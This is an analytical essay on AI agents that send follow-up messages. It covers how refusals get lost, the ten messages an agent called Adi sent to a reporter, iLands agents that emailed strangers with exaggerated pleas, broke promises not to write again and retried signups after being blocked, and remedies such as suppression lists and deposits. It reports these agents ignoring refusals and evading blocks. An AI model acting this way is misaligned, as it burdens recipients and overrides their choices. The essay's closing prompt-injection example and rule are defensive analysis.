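Some refusals never reach anyone who can act on them. American rules allow automated texts that cannot receive replies, as long as each text says so and gives another way to opt out. If a recipient replies "STOP" out of habit, the sender never receives it. A blogger had a similar experience when he or she sent a considered reply to a sales email and then received two template emails.

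When an agent reads its own mail, a refusal can arrive without any person seeing it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had connected an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals, partly to avoid reading the letters herself. If a pen pal asked the companion to stop, the only reader might be the agent that was set up to write to them.

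Other refusals are recorded in one system but don't reach the rest. Large companies often run email, texts and calls on separate systems, each with its own opt-out list. *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* reports that banks asked the FCC in 2025 to delay its broader opt-out rule because they had trouble passing on a refusal from one business unit to all the others. Human sales teams have the same difficulty, but an agent with access to several channels is more likely to expose it. If a recipient unsubscribes from email, the agent may detect only that email has stopped working and try the phone.

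A refusal can also disappear from the agent's memory. A language model does not retain earlier conversations by itself, so the software has to store notes and add the relevant ones to its prompt. Feng and colleagues examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including a memory component called Ombre Brain. Ombre Brain scores each memory for importance and emotion and archives memories as they fade, which happens more slowly if they are important, intense or often recalled. Under a formula like this, a polite refusal could fade sooner than an angry one.

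An assistant that remembers a refusal may still repeat the offer if only an instruction to the model prevents it. The prompt for GAIA, one of the assistants in the study, includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, but Feng and colleagues found no code that enforces this. In other projects, ordinary code blocks a message whatever the model's output. Sentient, for example, holds notifications this way during quiet hours. Feng and colleagues recommend storing refusals as fixed rules instead of as instructions to the model.

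For a follow-up agent, the fixed rule is a suppression list kept outside the model. Code checks the list immediately before sending each message, including those already queued. The agent can add names to the list but not remove them. The list has to record the person as well as the address, or a refusal by email will not prevent a call. If the system cannot reach the list, it should hold the message.

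### Ten messages about flowers

Silence is the most common response an agent gets and the hardest to interpret. *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, by Wilkins, describes a case from early 2026, when the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services on RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. He applied for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic and was accepted almost immediately. When he learned that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup, he lost interest and ignored a follow-up message that evening.

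The next day he found ten follow-up messages asking whether he had delivered the flowers, some only 30 minutes apart. The agent then emailed his work address. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* names the agent as Adi and says the ten messages came within 24 hours.

Rogers had applied for the job and promised a delivery, so he could expect a question about it. His silence was ambiguous, since he might have been on his way with the flowers. Adi was entitled to ask once, and perhaps again the next day. But Adi was wrong to treat each unanswered message as a reason to send another soon afterwards, and then to move to an address connected with Rogers's real job.

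A simple calculation shows how much an agent can learn from silence. Suppose some recipients are willing to reply and answer any given message 40% of the time, roughly the rate in the AdultCan trial, while the rest never answer. If a share w was willing at the start, the share still willing among those who have ignored n messages is

w × 0.6ⁿ / (w × 0.6ⁿ + 1 − w).

The table assumes that 80% of existing customers and 5% of strangers are willing at the start.

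| Messages ignored | Customers still willing to reply | Strangers still willing to reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% |
| 1 | 71% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 59% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 46% | 1.1% |

Silence supports sending a reminder to a customer but not to a stranger. A customer who ignores a message has probably missed it or put it off, while a stranger was probably never going to answer, and their silence makes that only slightly more certain. This holds whenever customers are much more willing to reply than strangers.

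The formula also assumes that each message gives the recipient a new chance to reply, which isn't true of messages sent 30 minutes apart. Someone who is asleep, in a meeting or out of signal misses all of them for the same reason, so ten unanswered messages in one evening are barely more informative than one. By messaging so often, Adi added to the burden on Rogers, but its principal learned little about whether he would deliver.

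An agent can make silence more useful by saying in advance what it will do if it gets no reply. Adi could have written, "If I don't hear from you by noon, I'll offer the job to someone else." Rogers could then have declined by doing nothing, and the startup would have had an answer at noon. This works only if the recipient can safely accept the consequence. A message that says "If I don't hear from you, I'll assume you agree" doesn't meet that condition, because it imposes an obligation on someone who hasn't replied.

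### One follow-up, or another greeting

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training its customisable chatbots to message people first, within limits. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user did not answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would stop.

Under that rule, Adi would have stopped after the message Rogers ignored on the first evening. The rule is easy to enforce in code because it doesn't require judging why someone is silent. It is stricter than the two follow-ups that suit a customer who asked for a quote, even though Meta's users had chosen to talk to the chatbot. The stricter limit makes sense because a reminder to resume a chat with a bot has so little purpose. Someone who forgets the chat has usually lost nothing, whereas a customer who forgets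 a quote may lose something.

Feng and colleagues examined projects whose developers treat silence very differently. They mainly compared four companions, which present the agent as a friend or partner, with four assistants, which help with tasks. Two of the assistants, GAIA and Sentient, send unprompted messages only when there is a useful reason. GAIA sends them only about explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking. Sentient uses a model to decide whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the timing and the suggestions it has already made.

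In the companion Miru, a long silence or an unanswered message can be the reason to send a light greeting. Its prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. However, Miru's code checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers anything. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat has a weaker safeguard. It wakes the model after a set period of silence and sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the output includes a specific marker for taking no action, so the user gets a message even if the model omits the marker by mistake.

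Refusals have equally varied results. In N.E.K.O., a companion, turning down a mini-game only delays the next invitation. Leon, an assistant, makes similar suggestions less often, but only if a model classifies the answer as a refusal. The model could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognise it as one. Miru writes the user's response into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. A user who declines a chat therefore cannot tell whether the companion will leave them alone or try a warmer approach next time.

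Feng and colleagues read the code but did not run it. They chose the projects for comparison, so the results don't show how common each design is. The agents they studied write to their own users, who can change the settings or delete the software. A recipient who never installed the agent can do neither, so sending by default unless the model blocks the message would be much worse in a follow-up agent. The safer default is to send nothing unless the model gives a reason to send and the code finds no rule against it.

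### Asking again after a no

Re-asking means repeating a request to someone who has already declined it. The best-developed rules on re-asking apply to websites that ask permission to use people's data.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces to manipulate users or impair their free choice. The Act lets the European Commission issue guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, especially through disruptive pop-ups. The Act sets no waiting period before a platform may ask again. The ban covers only a platform's own interface, so it would not usually apply to an agent that emails people on behalf of a sign-maker.

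California requires a business to wait at least 12 months before asking a consumer who has opted out of the sale or sharing of their personal information to allow it again. If the consumer tries to do something during that time that requires the sale or sharing, the state's regulations let the business tell them so and explain how to opt back in.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company wait six months after someone declines its request for consent before asking again "for the same purpose" (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It is mainly relevant to cookie banners, the notices that ask to store tracking data on a visitor's device.

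The proposal is not yet law, and the wait may get shorter. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its text would set the wait at four months (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The European Parliament had no position at that point, and the two institutions have to agree on a final text.

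The Commission also wanted to let people save their choice in a browser or operating system, so websites would not need to ask each time. In June, the privacy group noyb accused Google and some member states of trying to keep cookie banners. A saved choice would protect people better than any waiting period, because the refusal would last until they changed it.

### Whether a waiting period suits an agent

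A waiting period works fairly well for a cookie banner because visitors choose to come to the website, can dismiss the question in a second, and won't see it again unless they return. An agent, however, initiates the contact. If it asks again each time the waiting period ends, someone who always refuses will get 15 more requests in five years under a four-month wait, ten under a six-month wait and five under California's 12-month wait. Even five is hard to justify when the recipient is a stranger who refused the first time.

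Principals may also treat the minimum wait as a schedule. One who reads "no new request for six months" may set the agent to write again as soon as the six months are over. The agent would then write only because time had passed, even though the recipient's circumstances might not have changed.

Osborne Clarke notes that the meaning of "the same purpose" is uncertain for services with several partly different functions. It would be even less certain for an agent that writes its own messages. A café owner who declines a new sign might be offered menu boards a week later, then window lettering, then a free design consultation. Each offer could pass as a new purpose, just as a caller can get around Florida's limit by raising a new subject. A rule for agents would have to cover any request that serves the same underlying goal, in this case selling to the café owner.

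California's exception is a better guide than its 12-month waiting period because it depends on something the consumer does. An agent could likewise wait to ask again until the recipient reopens the matter, or until something changes that the recipient would consider relevant to their refusal. A colleague who couldn't supply a figure because the accounts weren't finished can reasonably expect another request when they are. A customer who declined a service contract might reconsider when the product's warranty ends. A waiting period is still a useful additional limit in these cases, since an agent can be too quick to decide that a change is relevant.

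A stranger's refusal should stand unless they reopen the matter themselves. A café owner who declined a sign reopens it if she later asks the sign-maker for a price. Renaming her café doesn't reopen it, though the sign-maker may see the new name as a good reason to write. In Britain, if her refusal was an objection to marketing, his agent should not have been monitoring her website for sales opportunities.

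## Limiting the total when many agents contact one person

Many agents can together overwhelm a person even if each has a good reason to write, sends one polite email and stops at the first refusal. If 1,000 agents each email one of the same 100 people, whose addresses are easy to find, each person gets ten emails on average. If the agents choose at random, the person contacted most gets about 18.

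The average number of messages per person is

number of agents × messages per agent ÷ number of people they choose from.

A contact cap on each agent doesn't limit the total number of messages one person receives, because the number of agents can keep growing. The agents may also choose from a small group, since those that run on similar models and search the same websites tend to find the same people. If half of the 1,000 agents choose among the ten best-known people and the rest choose from all 100, each of the ten gets 55 emails and everyone else gets five.

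The agent that sends a person's 55th email usually can't see the other 54. Even if it could, it would have little reason not to send its own, as the congestion models showed. Limiting the total requires either someone who can count messages from every sender or a price that deters some senders.

### The iLands emails

iLands is a platform where people create AI agents with their own names, memories and email addresses. In September 2026, its agents emailed so many strangers asking for paid work that several news outlets covered it.

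The agents needed money to pay for computing. A post by Smith (2026) reproduces an explanation from the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang. Agents spend tokens, worth about $1 per thousand, whenever they think, reply or create something. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day, so its starting balance lasts two to six weeks. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest, and iLands was covering much of the computing cost itself.

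At these prices, almost any email is worth sending. A $25 commission covers an average agent's costs for more than three months. If an email costs ten tokens, or one cent, the agent breaks even with one such sale per 2,500 emails.

Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the agents wrote to journalists, lawyers and academics. One offered to check an article's facts for $20, and another had found small errors in out-of-print maps. A third claimed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and offered, for a fee, to describe what happened. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith describes getting more than a dozen emails in three days, typically offering to do, for about $25, the kind of research Smith does for a living.

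Some of the emails appealed to sympathy. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent named Yun, which had received no orders in 26 days and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. The appeal exaggerated the danger, since by Tang's figures fewer than 1% of agents had run out of tokens, and those could recover. But an appeal like this can still make refusing unpleasant, much as a fundraiser at the door can.

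Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, began noticing the emails on 9 September. He told Koebler that he had received about 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. If 40 different agents each wrote once, a limit of one email per agent would not have stopped any of the emails.

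One agent's public log shows that an individual sender can be restrained. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes how an agent called Valdris emailed the games site Rascal News on 11 September to promote a short adventure it had written. The next day, Valdris read that another site, EN World, did not accept AI-generated work, so it didn't write to them. It later looked up contact details for three more outlets. When someone at Rascal replied with the site's policy against AI, Valdris recorded that Rascal had said no. That is roughly what a good agent should do, but a note in Valdris's memory doesn't stop the platform's other agents from pitching to Rascal.

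Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". This may well be true, because the agents had similar goals, a shrinking budget and access to the same web pages, so they didn't need an order to act alike. But iLands had designed the budget and given the agents email, so it could still be responsible without having issued a directive. Tang seems to have accepted some of this. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, an article by the iLands agent favour_ilands, quotes him as saying that "agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox".

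iLands added an unsubscribe link by the middle of September. Koebler confirmed that recipients could use it to stop either one kind of email or all email from the platform. Tang said the company was still reviewing three other measures: deduplication across agents (so that several don't approach the same person), rate limits and controls for stopping contact. It is unclear whether any of them followed.

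An unsubscribe link helps only if the agents stay within the platform's email system and act on refusals. Antipov (2026), *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, reports that some agents promised not to write again unless they got a reply, then repeated their offers. Others tried to open accounts on the social network Mastodon, one 19 times, and some sent personal pleas to administrators who had blocked them. Antipov gives no source for these details, so they are less certain than Sebo's count.

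By 23 October, the platform had grown to 77,508 active agents, according to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*. If each agent emailed one person from the same group of 1,000 journalists and researchers, each person would get about 78 emails on average.

The same page presented cold emails as success stories. One featured agent emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin asking for work and won a paid commission. Another wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord and became the platform's first verified earner of US dollars. The page also celebrated earnings under a "First Paycheck" programme. This rewards agents and their owners for trying to email strangers, though the page doesn't instruct them to. A better example to promote would be the songwriting agent, also featured on the page, that opened a public shop instead of writing to people.

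Reducing the agents' need for money might limit the total number of messages more than the unsubscribe link does. In an undated *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, users complain that many agents cannot support themselves and ask for ways to take part without spending much. Those agents have the strongest reason to look for money outside the platform.

### Asking every seller at once

Buying agents can put a similar load on suppliers. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer that needs one item by a deadline and must decide how many sellers to negotiate with at the same time. Suppose each seller accepts the buyer's highest price with probability q. After m sellers, one more makes a difference only if all m refuse and the new one accepts. The agent therefore keeps adding sellers while

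G × q × (1 − q)^m > κ,

where G is the gain from finding a seller and κ is the cost of one more negotiation. (The full model also charges for the trouble caused when several sellers accept and the buyer needs only one.) If negotiating costs nothing and extra acceptances cause no trouble, the agent contacts every seller.

Suppose finding a seller who accepts is worth $100 to a buyer, and each seller has a 20% chance of accepting. If each negotiation costs the buyer one cent, the buyer's agent contacts 35 sellers at once. If each seller also spends 12 minutes on a quote, and the agent counts that time as a $5 cost (at $25 an hour), it contacts seven. With no deadline, the agent could ask one seller at a time and would contact about five on average. Xu and Zhu accept that asking one at a time is at least as good when the buyer can cheaply retry.

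Contacting more sellers also lets the buyer offer less. In one of Xu and Zhu's simulated markets, the buyer's best plan is to approach 13 of 20 sellers and offer at most about 65% of the average price that sellers would accept. Each seller has only a 16% chance of agreeing, but the buyer has a 90% chance of getting the item. On average, two sellers accept and the buyer has to turn one of them down, while the other 11 negotiate without reaching a deal.

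Xu and Zhu recommend limiting how often agents can contact each seller, adding a waiting period between contacts, and including the seller's attention in κ. They propose these limits as responsible practice and did not test them. If each buyer counts only its own requests, the total can still be large. When 200 buyers each contact seven sellers from a group of 50, each seller gets an average of 28 requests. An online marketplace could solve this by keeping one count per seller across all buyers, since the requests already pass through it.

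### Who pays for a limit

The possible remedies put the cost on different people, and each can block a message that the recipient would have wanted.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Whom it may wrongly shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared register of refusals | Recipients who sign up and senders who check it | Any sender the recipient would have made an exception for |
| Limit set by a platform | The platform and its users, in lost business | An agent with a better reason that writes after the limit is reached |
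| Filters and call screening | Providers, and recipients who look for mistakes | A job applicant, or a clinic ringing from an unfamiliar number |
| An agent that answers for the recipient | The recipient, in fees and privacy | People who explain themselves badly |
| Computational postage | Every sender, in computing time | Volunteer groups with long mailing lists, and people with slow computers |
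| Attention bonds | Mainly senders of unwelcome messages | People who cannot afford to risk a deposit |

### Registers and shared lists

A do-not-call register lets a person refuse calls from every law-abiding caller at once. Agents make compliance easier, since software can check a register before each call with almost no effort. But registers don't stop all unwanted calls. The American one covers sales calls but exempts charities, political campaigns and pollsters, and fraudulent callers ignore it.

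Email is harder, because a list of people who don't want spam is also a list of working addresses that spammers could misuse. Partly for this reason, the US Federal Trade Commission advised Congress against a national do-not-email register in 2004. Scrambling the stored addresses would help, since a sender could then check only addresses it already had. But an agent that guesses addresses, as the AI Village agents did, could check its guesses against the register to learn which were real.

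Registers also only let people accept all contact or refuse all of it. A café owner can refuse all sales calls, but cannot ask for at most two a week. To enforce such a limit, the register would have to record every contact, creating a central file of who had tried to reach whom.

A smaller shared list among agent platforms would avoid some of these problems. It could record that Rascal refuses pitches from any AI, so that agents like Valdris on other platforms would not contact the site. Each entry would need to state how broad the refusal was, because someone who turns down one research offer hasn't necessarily refused all of them. Platforms would also have to trust each other not to use the list to find prospects.

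### Limits set by the platform

A platform that sends its agents' email can count how many messages each person receives from all of them. A limit of one a week would have reduced Sebo's 40 emails to one. But the first agent to write would have used up the limit even if another had a better reason to write, which would encourage agents to send emails before doing much research. The platform could avoid this by collecting a week's proposed emails and sending only the most relevant one.

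But a person's total still grows with the number of platforms. If fifty platforms each limit themselves to one email a week per person, someone could still receive fifty a week. In late August, the founder of the database software company DB Pro heard from two agents that had found the same comment in an online discussion. One, from iLands, offered research on competitors. The other criticised DB Pro's pricing and offered help with marketing. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* identifies the second agent as belonging to another company, Organ, so deduplication at iLands would have made no difference.

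Some agents have no platform to limit them. The agent that sent Schneier its security findings said it was running its own mail server.

Broodnet, an email host for agents, has a much stricter rule. Its agents can receive mail from anyone but can send it only to addresses within the same account, such as their operator's. This prevents cold emails completely, but it also stops agents from answering customers who write first, so it suits agents that collect information better than agents that deal with the public. A looser rule would let agents reply to strangers but not start conversations with them.

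### Filters and screening

The recipient's mailbox provider is better placed to limit the total because it sees messages from every platform. Providers have become stricter with mass senders. Satish M (2026) reports in *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* that Gmail has been rejecting more non-compliant bulk mail since November 2025. But an agent that sends a few authenticated, differently worded emails may not break bulk rules or resemble known spam.

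Better relevance filters also don't help when every message is relevant enough to pass. Kgomo received an email from an iLands agent that made a specific criticism of a publishing project and offered a short paid report. It was harder to dismiss than a generic pitch because its argument was worth considering. Kgomo points out that if many senders can do this, each message may deserve a moment of attention, but nobody has time for them all.

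A provider could instead limit how many strangers' messages appear each day, without needing senders to cooperate. It could put messages from first-time senders in a separate folder, show the five most promising and keep the rest searchable. Delivering the messages in a few batches a day might also reduce stress, as it did in the Indian notification experiment. The main risk is that an urgent message waits in the folder, so recipients would need a way to let expected senders through.

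Kgomo proposes that agents' emails carry a verifiable stamp showing who authorised the agent and who can stop it. Providers could then count messages by who authorised the agent instead of by domain, so using many domains to avoid limits would be harder. The stamp alone wouldn't reduce the load, since 1,000 stamped agents would still send ten emails to each of 100 people. The system would also need an exception for anonymous senders, or it could shut out whistleblowers.

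Phones can screen calls in a similar way, using software from Google and Apple that asks unknown callers why they are ringing and shows the answer before the owner picks up. This worked well against recordings that could not answer. But an AI caller can give a fluent reason and wait as long as necessary, while a nurse with twenty patients to ring may hang up.

Recipients can also use their own agent to read messages and decline the ones they don't want. This saves the most attention, but the sender's agent can keep trying different approaches until one gets through. Two agents can also keep answering each other, like the pair that exchanged messages for nine days, so the recipient's agent needs a limit on replies. Unwanted messages should usually get no answer, because even a refusal confirms that the address works.

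An agent that reads someone's mail also reads what other people wrote to them. *Irish DPC* (Touil, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator said several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages read by their agents. This removes one objection, but the people who wrote those messages still had no say in whether an agent read them.

### Postage paid in computing time

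*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposes that instead of charging senders money, an email system could require their computers to solve a small puzzle for each message. The puzzle depends on the message and the recipient, so the sender can't reuse a solution, and the recipient's computer can check it almost instantly. People could exempt their regular correspondents.

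If each email requires a ten-second puzzle, someone who writes to ten strangers a day will hardly notice, while one computer working around the clock can send at most 8,640 emails a day. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no level of difficulty would deter spammers without stopping other senders too. Spammers could use hijacked computers, so the puzzles would have to be very hard. Data from a large internet provider indicated that puzzles this hard would prevent many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

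Cheap cloud computing makes the objection stronger for follow-up agents. If a processor costs five cents an hour to rent, a ten-second puzzle adds about a hundredth of a cent to the cost of an email. Adding ten cents, the attention cost in the earlier example, would require a two-hour puzzle. A company could rent thousands of processors and charge its customers for them, while a person with an ordinary laptop would wait two hours to send one email to a stranger.

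Computational postage also requires the same computation for a welcome message as for an unwelcome one. The sender spends money on electricity and hardware, and the recipient gets nothing. A cash stamp would avoid that waste, but a student asking a sensible question would still pay as much as a company sending an irrelevant offer.

### A deposit the recipient can keep

Attention bonds charge mainly for unwelcome messages. In the scheme proposed by Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, a stranger puts down a deposit with each message, but known contacts don't have to. The recipient reads the message and can then keep the deposit or return it.

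In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each want to email one of 100 people. Suppose a sale is worth $200, an email costs one cent, and the deposit is $1. Only 200 of the agents have offers that suit the people they choose, and the other 800 are hoping to get lucky.

| | 200 agents with suitable offers | 800 agents without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average return | $4.00 | 40 cents |
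| Chance that the recipient keeps the deposit | 20% | 50% |
| Average gain without a deposit | $3.99 | 39 cents |
| Average gain with a deposit | $3.79 | Loss of 11 cents |

Without deposits, all 1,000 agents write and each person gets ten emails on average. Deposits deter 800 of the agents, which reduces the average to two. Recipients also collect an average of 20 cents per email, which more than covers the ten cents of attention in the earlier example. A student who has a question and only a 5% chance of annoying the recipient would lose five cents on average.

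The deposit also shortens sequences. If recipients keep it 20% of the time, the agent in the earlier $200 example stops after five messages instead of nine, and sooner if its later messages annoy more people. Recipients can set the deposit amount themselves. At $20, even the 200 agents with suitable offers would lose a cent on average, so someone as visible as Sebo could stop all of these emails without a filter.

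Loder and colleagues argue that bonds can leave recipients better off than a perfect filter would. The sender often knows something that isn't in the message, such as how carefully it chose the recipient, and its willingness to risk the bond reveals some of that knowledge.

The scheme depends heavily on how recipients behave. The DanChurchAid reminder suggested that many annoyed people do nothing, and they would not claim deposits either. If only 5% of recipients kept the deposit from an unsuitable offer, the 800 agents making such offers would earn 34 cents per email and all of them would write. But if people kept every deposit, the student would lose $1 on each question, while the 200 companies with suitable offers would still make $2.99.

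Follow-up agents would also create an opportunity for fraud. Someone could set up 10,000 websites for cafés that don't exist and collect $1 from every agent that wrote to them. Principals would then have to verify recipients before writing, which might discourage careless emails but would make honest ones more work. Someone would have to hold the deposits, move money between countries and settle disputes, all for amounts smaller than many bank fees.

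LinkedIn already uses a mild version of this idea. Messaging a stranger there uses a paid credit, which the sender gets back if the recipient replies within 90 days. A refusal counts as a reply, so the sender pays only when the recipient ignores the message, whereas an attention bond charges nothing for silence. But this also means that a recipient who takes the trouble to say no saves the sender money. The system works partly because LinkedIn controls both the accounts and the payments. No single company controls email, so the large mailbox providers would have to agree on a common system before a deposit could follow a message from one provider to another.

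## Writing and testing persistence rules for an agent

Until email has a shared limit of this kind, the principal has to provide most of the restraint by deciding what the agent may do and checking whether it obeys. Before choosing any numbers, the principal has to decide how persistent an agent may ethically be toward someone who never agreed to deal with it.

Four answers are plausible, and these four principals are a good test of them. A patient wants her insurer to pay a claim it has rejected. A tenant wants his landlord to fix the boiler. A salesperson wants cafés to buy signs, and a researcher wants to interview nurses who have left their jobs.

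### Only with permission

The strictest rule is that an agent may contact only people who have agreed to hear from it. The best argument for this rule is that people's attention is their own, so a stranger who uses a minute of it without asking has taken something, however useful the message. The rule also works when there are many agents, because a thousand agents without permission send nothing, whereas under the other three rules each could find a reason to write.

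Under that rule, the salesperson couldn't write to anyone new, which many café owners would welcome. The researcher's position is harder to accept, because asking a nurse for permission would itself break the rule. She could advertise for volunteers, but she would miss anyone who didn't see the advertisement. The rule looks worst when the message is a warning. Suppose an agent comparing bakeries for an office party notices that one bakery's order page shows customers' home addresses to anyone who visits. The bakery never agreed to hear from the agent, but it would want to know at once.

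Permission to contact someone also doesn't establish how often an agent should do so. An insurer invites its customers to call and a landlord gives tenants a phone number, but neither specifies how often they may call.

### Only contact the principal would have made

In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, DB Pro founder JayJay proposes the looser rule that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally. JayJay had received emails from two agents after posting one online comment, and thought both emails were relevant, brief and open about their origin. The problem was that an agent can do the same thing again as soon as it finishes. The rule is meant to restore the limit that human effort used to set, without banning useful introductions.

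It works fairly well for the salesperson and the researcher, as long as the principal applies it to the whole list. A salesperson who considers each of 5,000 cafés separately can honestly say he might have written to any of them, even though he would never have written to all 5,000.

If an agent may do only what its user would have done, the patient's agent has to give up after an hour on hold, because she is ill and would have given up by then. She loses its help when she most needs it. The same rule lets an agent call ten times for a thick-skinned salesperson who would willingly do so. The rule is a sensible limit on whom an agent approaches, but a poor guide to how long it should pursue a valid claim.

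### While the benefit exceeds the cost

A third answer is to apply the earlier formula and allow contact to continue while its expected benefit to everyone outweighs the burden on the recipient's attention. Its main attraction is that it gives the recipient's time the same weight as the principal's. It allows the warning to the bakery, which the permission rule blocks, and forbids a sixth sales email that the law may allow.

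The weakness of sending a message whenever its expected benefit exceeds the annoyance it causes is that silence protects recipients less when the study is more important. Suppose the researcher believes that each interview about hospital errors will prevent $2,000 of harm, and that one more message to a silent nurse has a 1% chance of securing an interview. The message is then worth $20 on average, so the agent should send it even if it causes $5 of annoyance. Under this rule, the agent should keep writing to her until the chance falls below 0.25%.

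The rule also produces an odd result for the patient. If the insurer pays her $3,000, its loss cancels her gain, so the payment adds nothing to the total. A defender of the rule can reply that she needs the money more, and that insurance is worth little if insurers don't pay valid claims. Both points are reasonable, but the agent would have to put a value on them while working for one side.

### In proportion to what the recipient owes

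The fourth answer ties persistence to what the recipient owes the sender. An insurer that owes a customer a decision can't reasonably object to a request for it, nor can a landlord who owes a repair object to a reminder. Cafés and nurses owe nothing to the salesperson or the researcher who contacts them, so each gets at most one request. The other rules miss this difference, since the landlord may find the tenant's messages as annoying as the café owner finds the salesperson's.

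A rule that increases persistence with the amount owed is hard to defend when the debtor has no money. Someone who owed £20,000 would get more calls than someone who owed £200, even though no number of calls could produce the money. The sender also usually decides what the recipient owes. British Gas's system kept billing Lisa Ferguson when she owed nothing, and a salesperson may feel that anyone who accepted a free sample owes a reply.

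A better version of the rule counts only duties the recipient can perform now. A landlord can book a plumber today, but a debtor with no money can at most agree to a payment plan, and another call won't change that.

| Case | Only with permission | Only contact the principal would have made | While benefit exceeds cost | In proportion to what the recipient owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and insurer | Allowed, with no limit | Ends when she would have given up | Depends on how the agent values the payment | Continues until the insurer decides the claim properly |
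| Tenant and landlord | Allowed, with no limit | Ends when he would have given up | Continues, because heating is worth more than the landlord's time | Continues until the boiler works |
| Salesperson and cafés | None without consent | Cafés he would have chosen himself | A few messages to likely buyers | One request at most |
| Researcher and nurses | Volunteers only | Nurses she would have chosen herself | Possibly many messages, if the study matters | One request at most |

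The rules work better together because each fails in different cases. The personal-contact rule can determine whom the agent contacts, and the recipient's duty can set the maximum number of follow-ups. The cost formula can then lower that number but never raise it, so an important cause does not justify pestering. Permission matters most when the recipient refuses it. The agent then stops contacting them, and if they still owe something, the principal can file a formal complaint or go to court.

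### When the recipient is an institution

Some institutions save money when people give up on valid claims. Requesting the same document twice or keeping callers on hold for an hour costs a company little and leads some customers to drop their claims. Behavioural economists call such obstacles "sludge". A sick person with a job usually runs out of patience before a large company gives in, but an agent pursuing the claim for her won't.

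Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects 1,000 claims worth $400 each, and each dispute costs it $45 in staff time. If only 100 patients persist until they are paid, the insurer spends $44,500, which is $355,500 less than paying every claim at the start. If agents help 900 patients persist, it spends $400,500, which is $500 more than paying every claim at the start. The insurer then has a financial reason to stop rejecting valid claims. Stopping would also help patients without agents and end most of the calls.

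This is the strongest argument for tireless agents, and a principal who cares about recipients should take it seriously. But it depends on the claims being valid. An agent makes weak claims just as easy to pursue as valid ones, and an insurer facing thousands of weak claims may add more obstacles, such as accepting calls only from people.

Staff at the institution are recipients too. The employee who takes the call did not write the rejection policy and usually cannot reverse it. If 200 patients' agents each ring twice a day and each call takes five minutes, they use about 33 hours of staff time a day, the work of four people. Patients who ring for themselves then wait behind the agents.

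The insurer pays for those 33 hours and can reduce them by deciding claims properly, so to that extent the cost is not an externality, as it would be for a stranger. But the employee has to hear the same demand all day and other callers have to wait, though none of them can settle the claim. The argument for persistence therefore justifies pressing the institution, but not wearing down the employees who answer its phone.

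The patient's agent should write in the existing case file, quote the reference number, and ask who can decide the claim and by what date. It should then wait until that date. If the insurer misses it, a formal complaint or an appeal to a regulator will help more than more calls to someone with no power to decide. The agent should never search for an employee's personal phone number or social media account.

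An agent should treat a private landlord with one flat, or a clinic with one receptionist, more like an individual than like an insurer. The rule also can't simply allow individuals' agents to follow up without limit and forbid companies' agents to do so. An insurer can buy agents to chase patients for unpaid premiums, and it can afford more of them. A patient chasing an insurer is in a different position because the insurer has a duty it is able to perform and can end the messages by performing it.

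### What developers' rules require

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, including some that concern people other than the user. Principals can use these as a starting point for their own rules, but most are too general to use alone.

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), under which Claude is meant to act for its principals but also to care about the wellbeing of other people it deals with. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which would rule out the invented testimonials that the AI Village agents sent to promote their puzzle game.

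The constitution gives recipients limited control over an agent's follow-ups. If a business's instructions conflict with a user's goals, Claude should generally side with the business, but not if that means causing significant harm to third parties. One unwanted email is not significant harm by most standards. Claude should also treat instructions inside an email as information, not as commands. This is sensible, because otherwise a debtor could write "mark this invoice as paid" and an agent might do it. But "please stop writing to me" is also an instruction from someone who is not a principal. Claude should take it into account, and often will stop, but the recipient has no authority to make it stop. The principal can give recipients that authority by writing a rule that any refusal ends the sequence.

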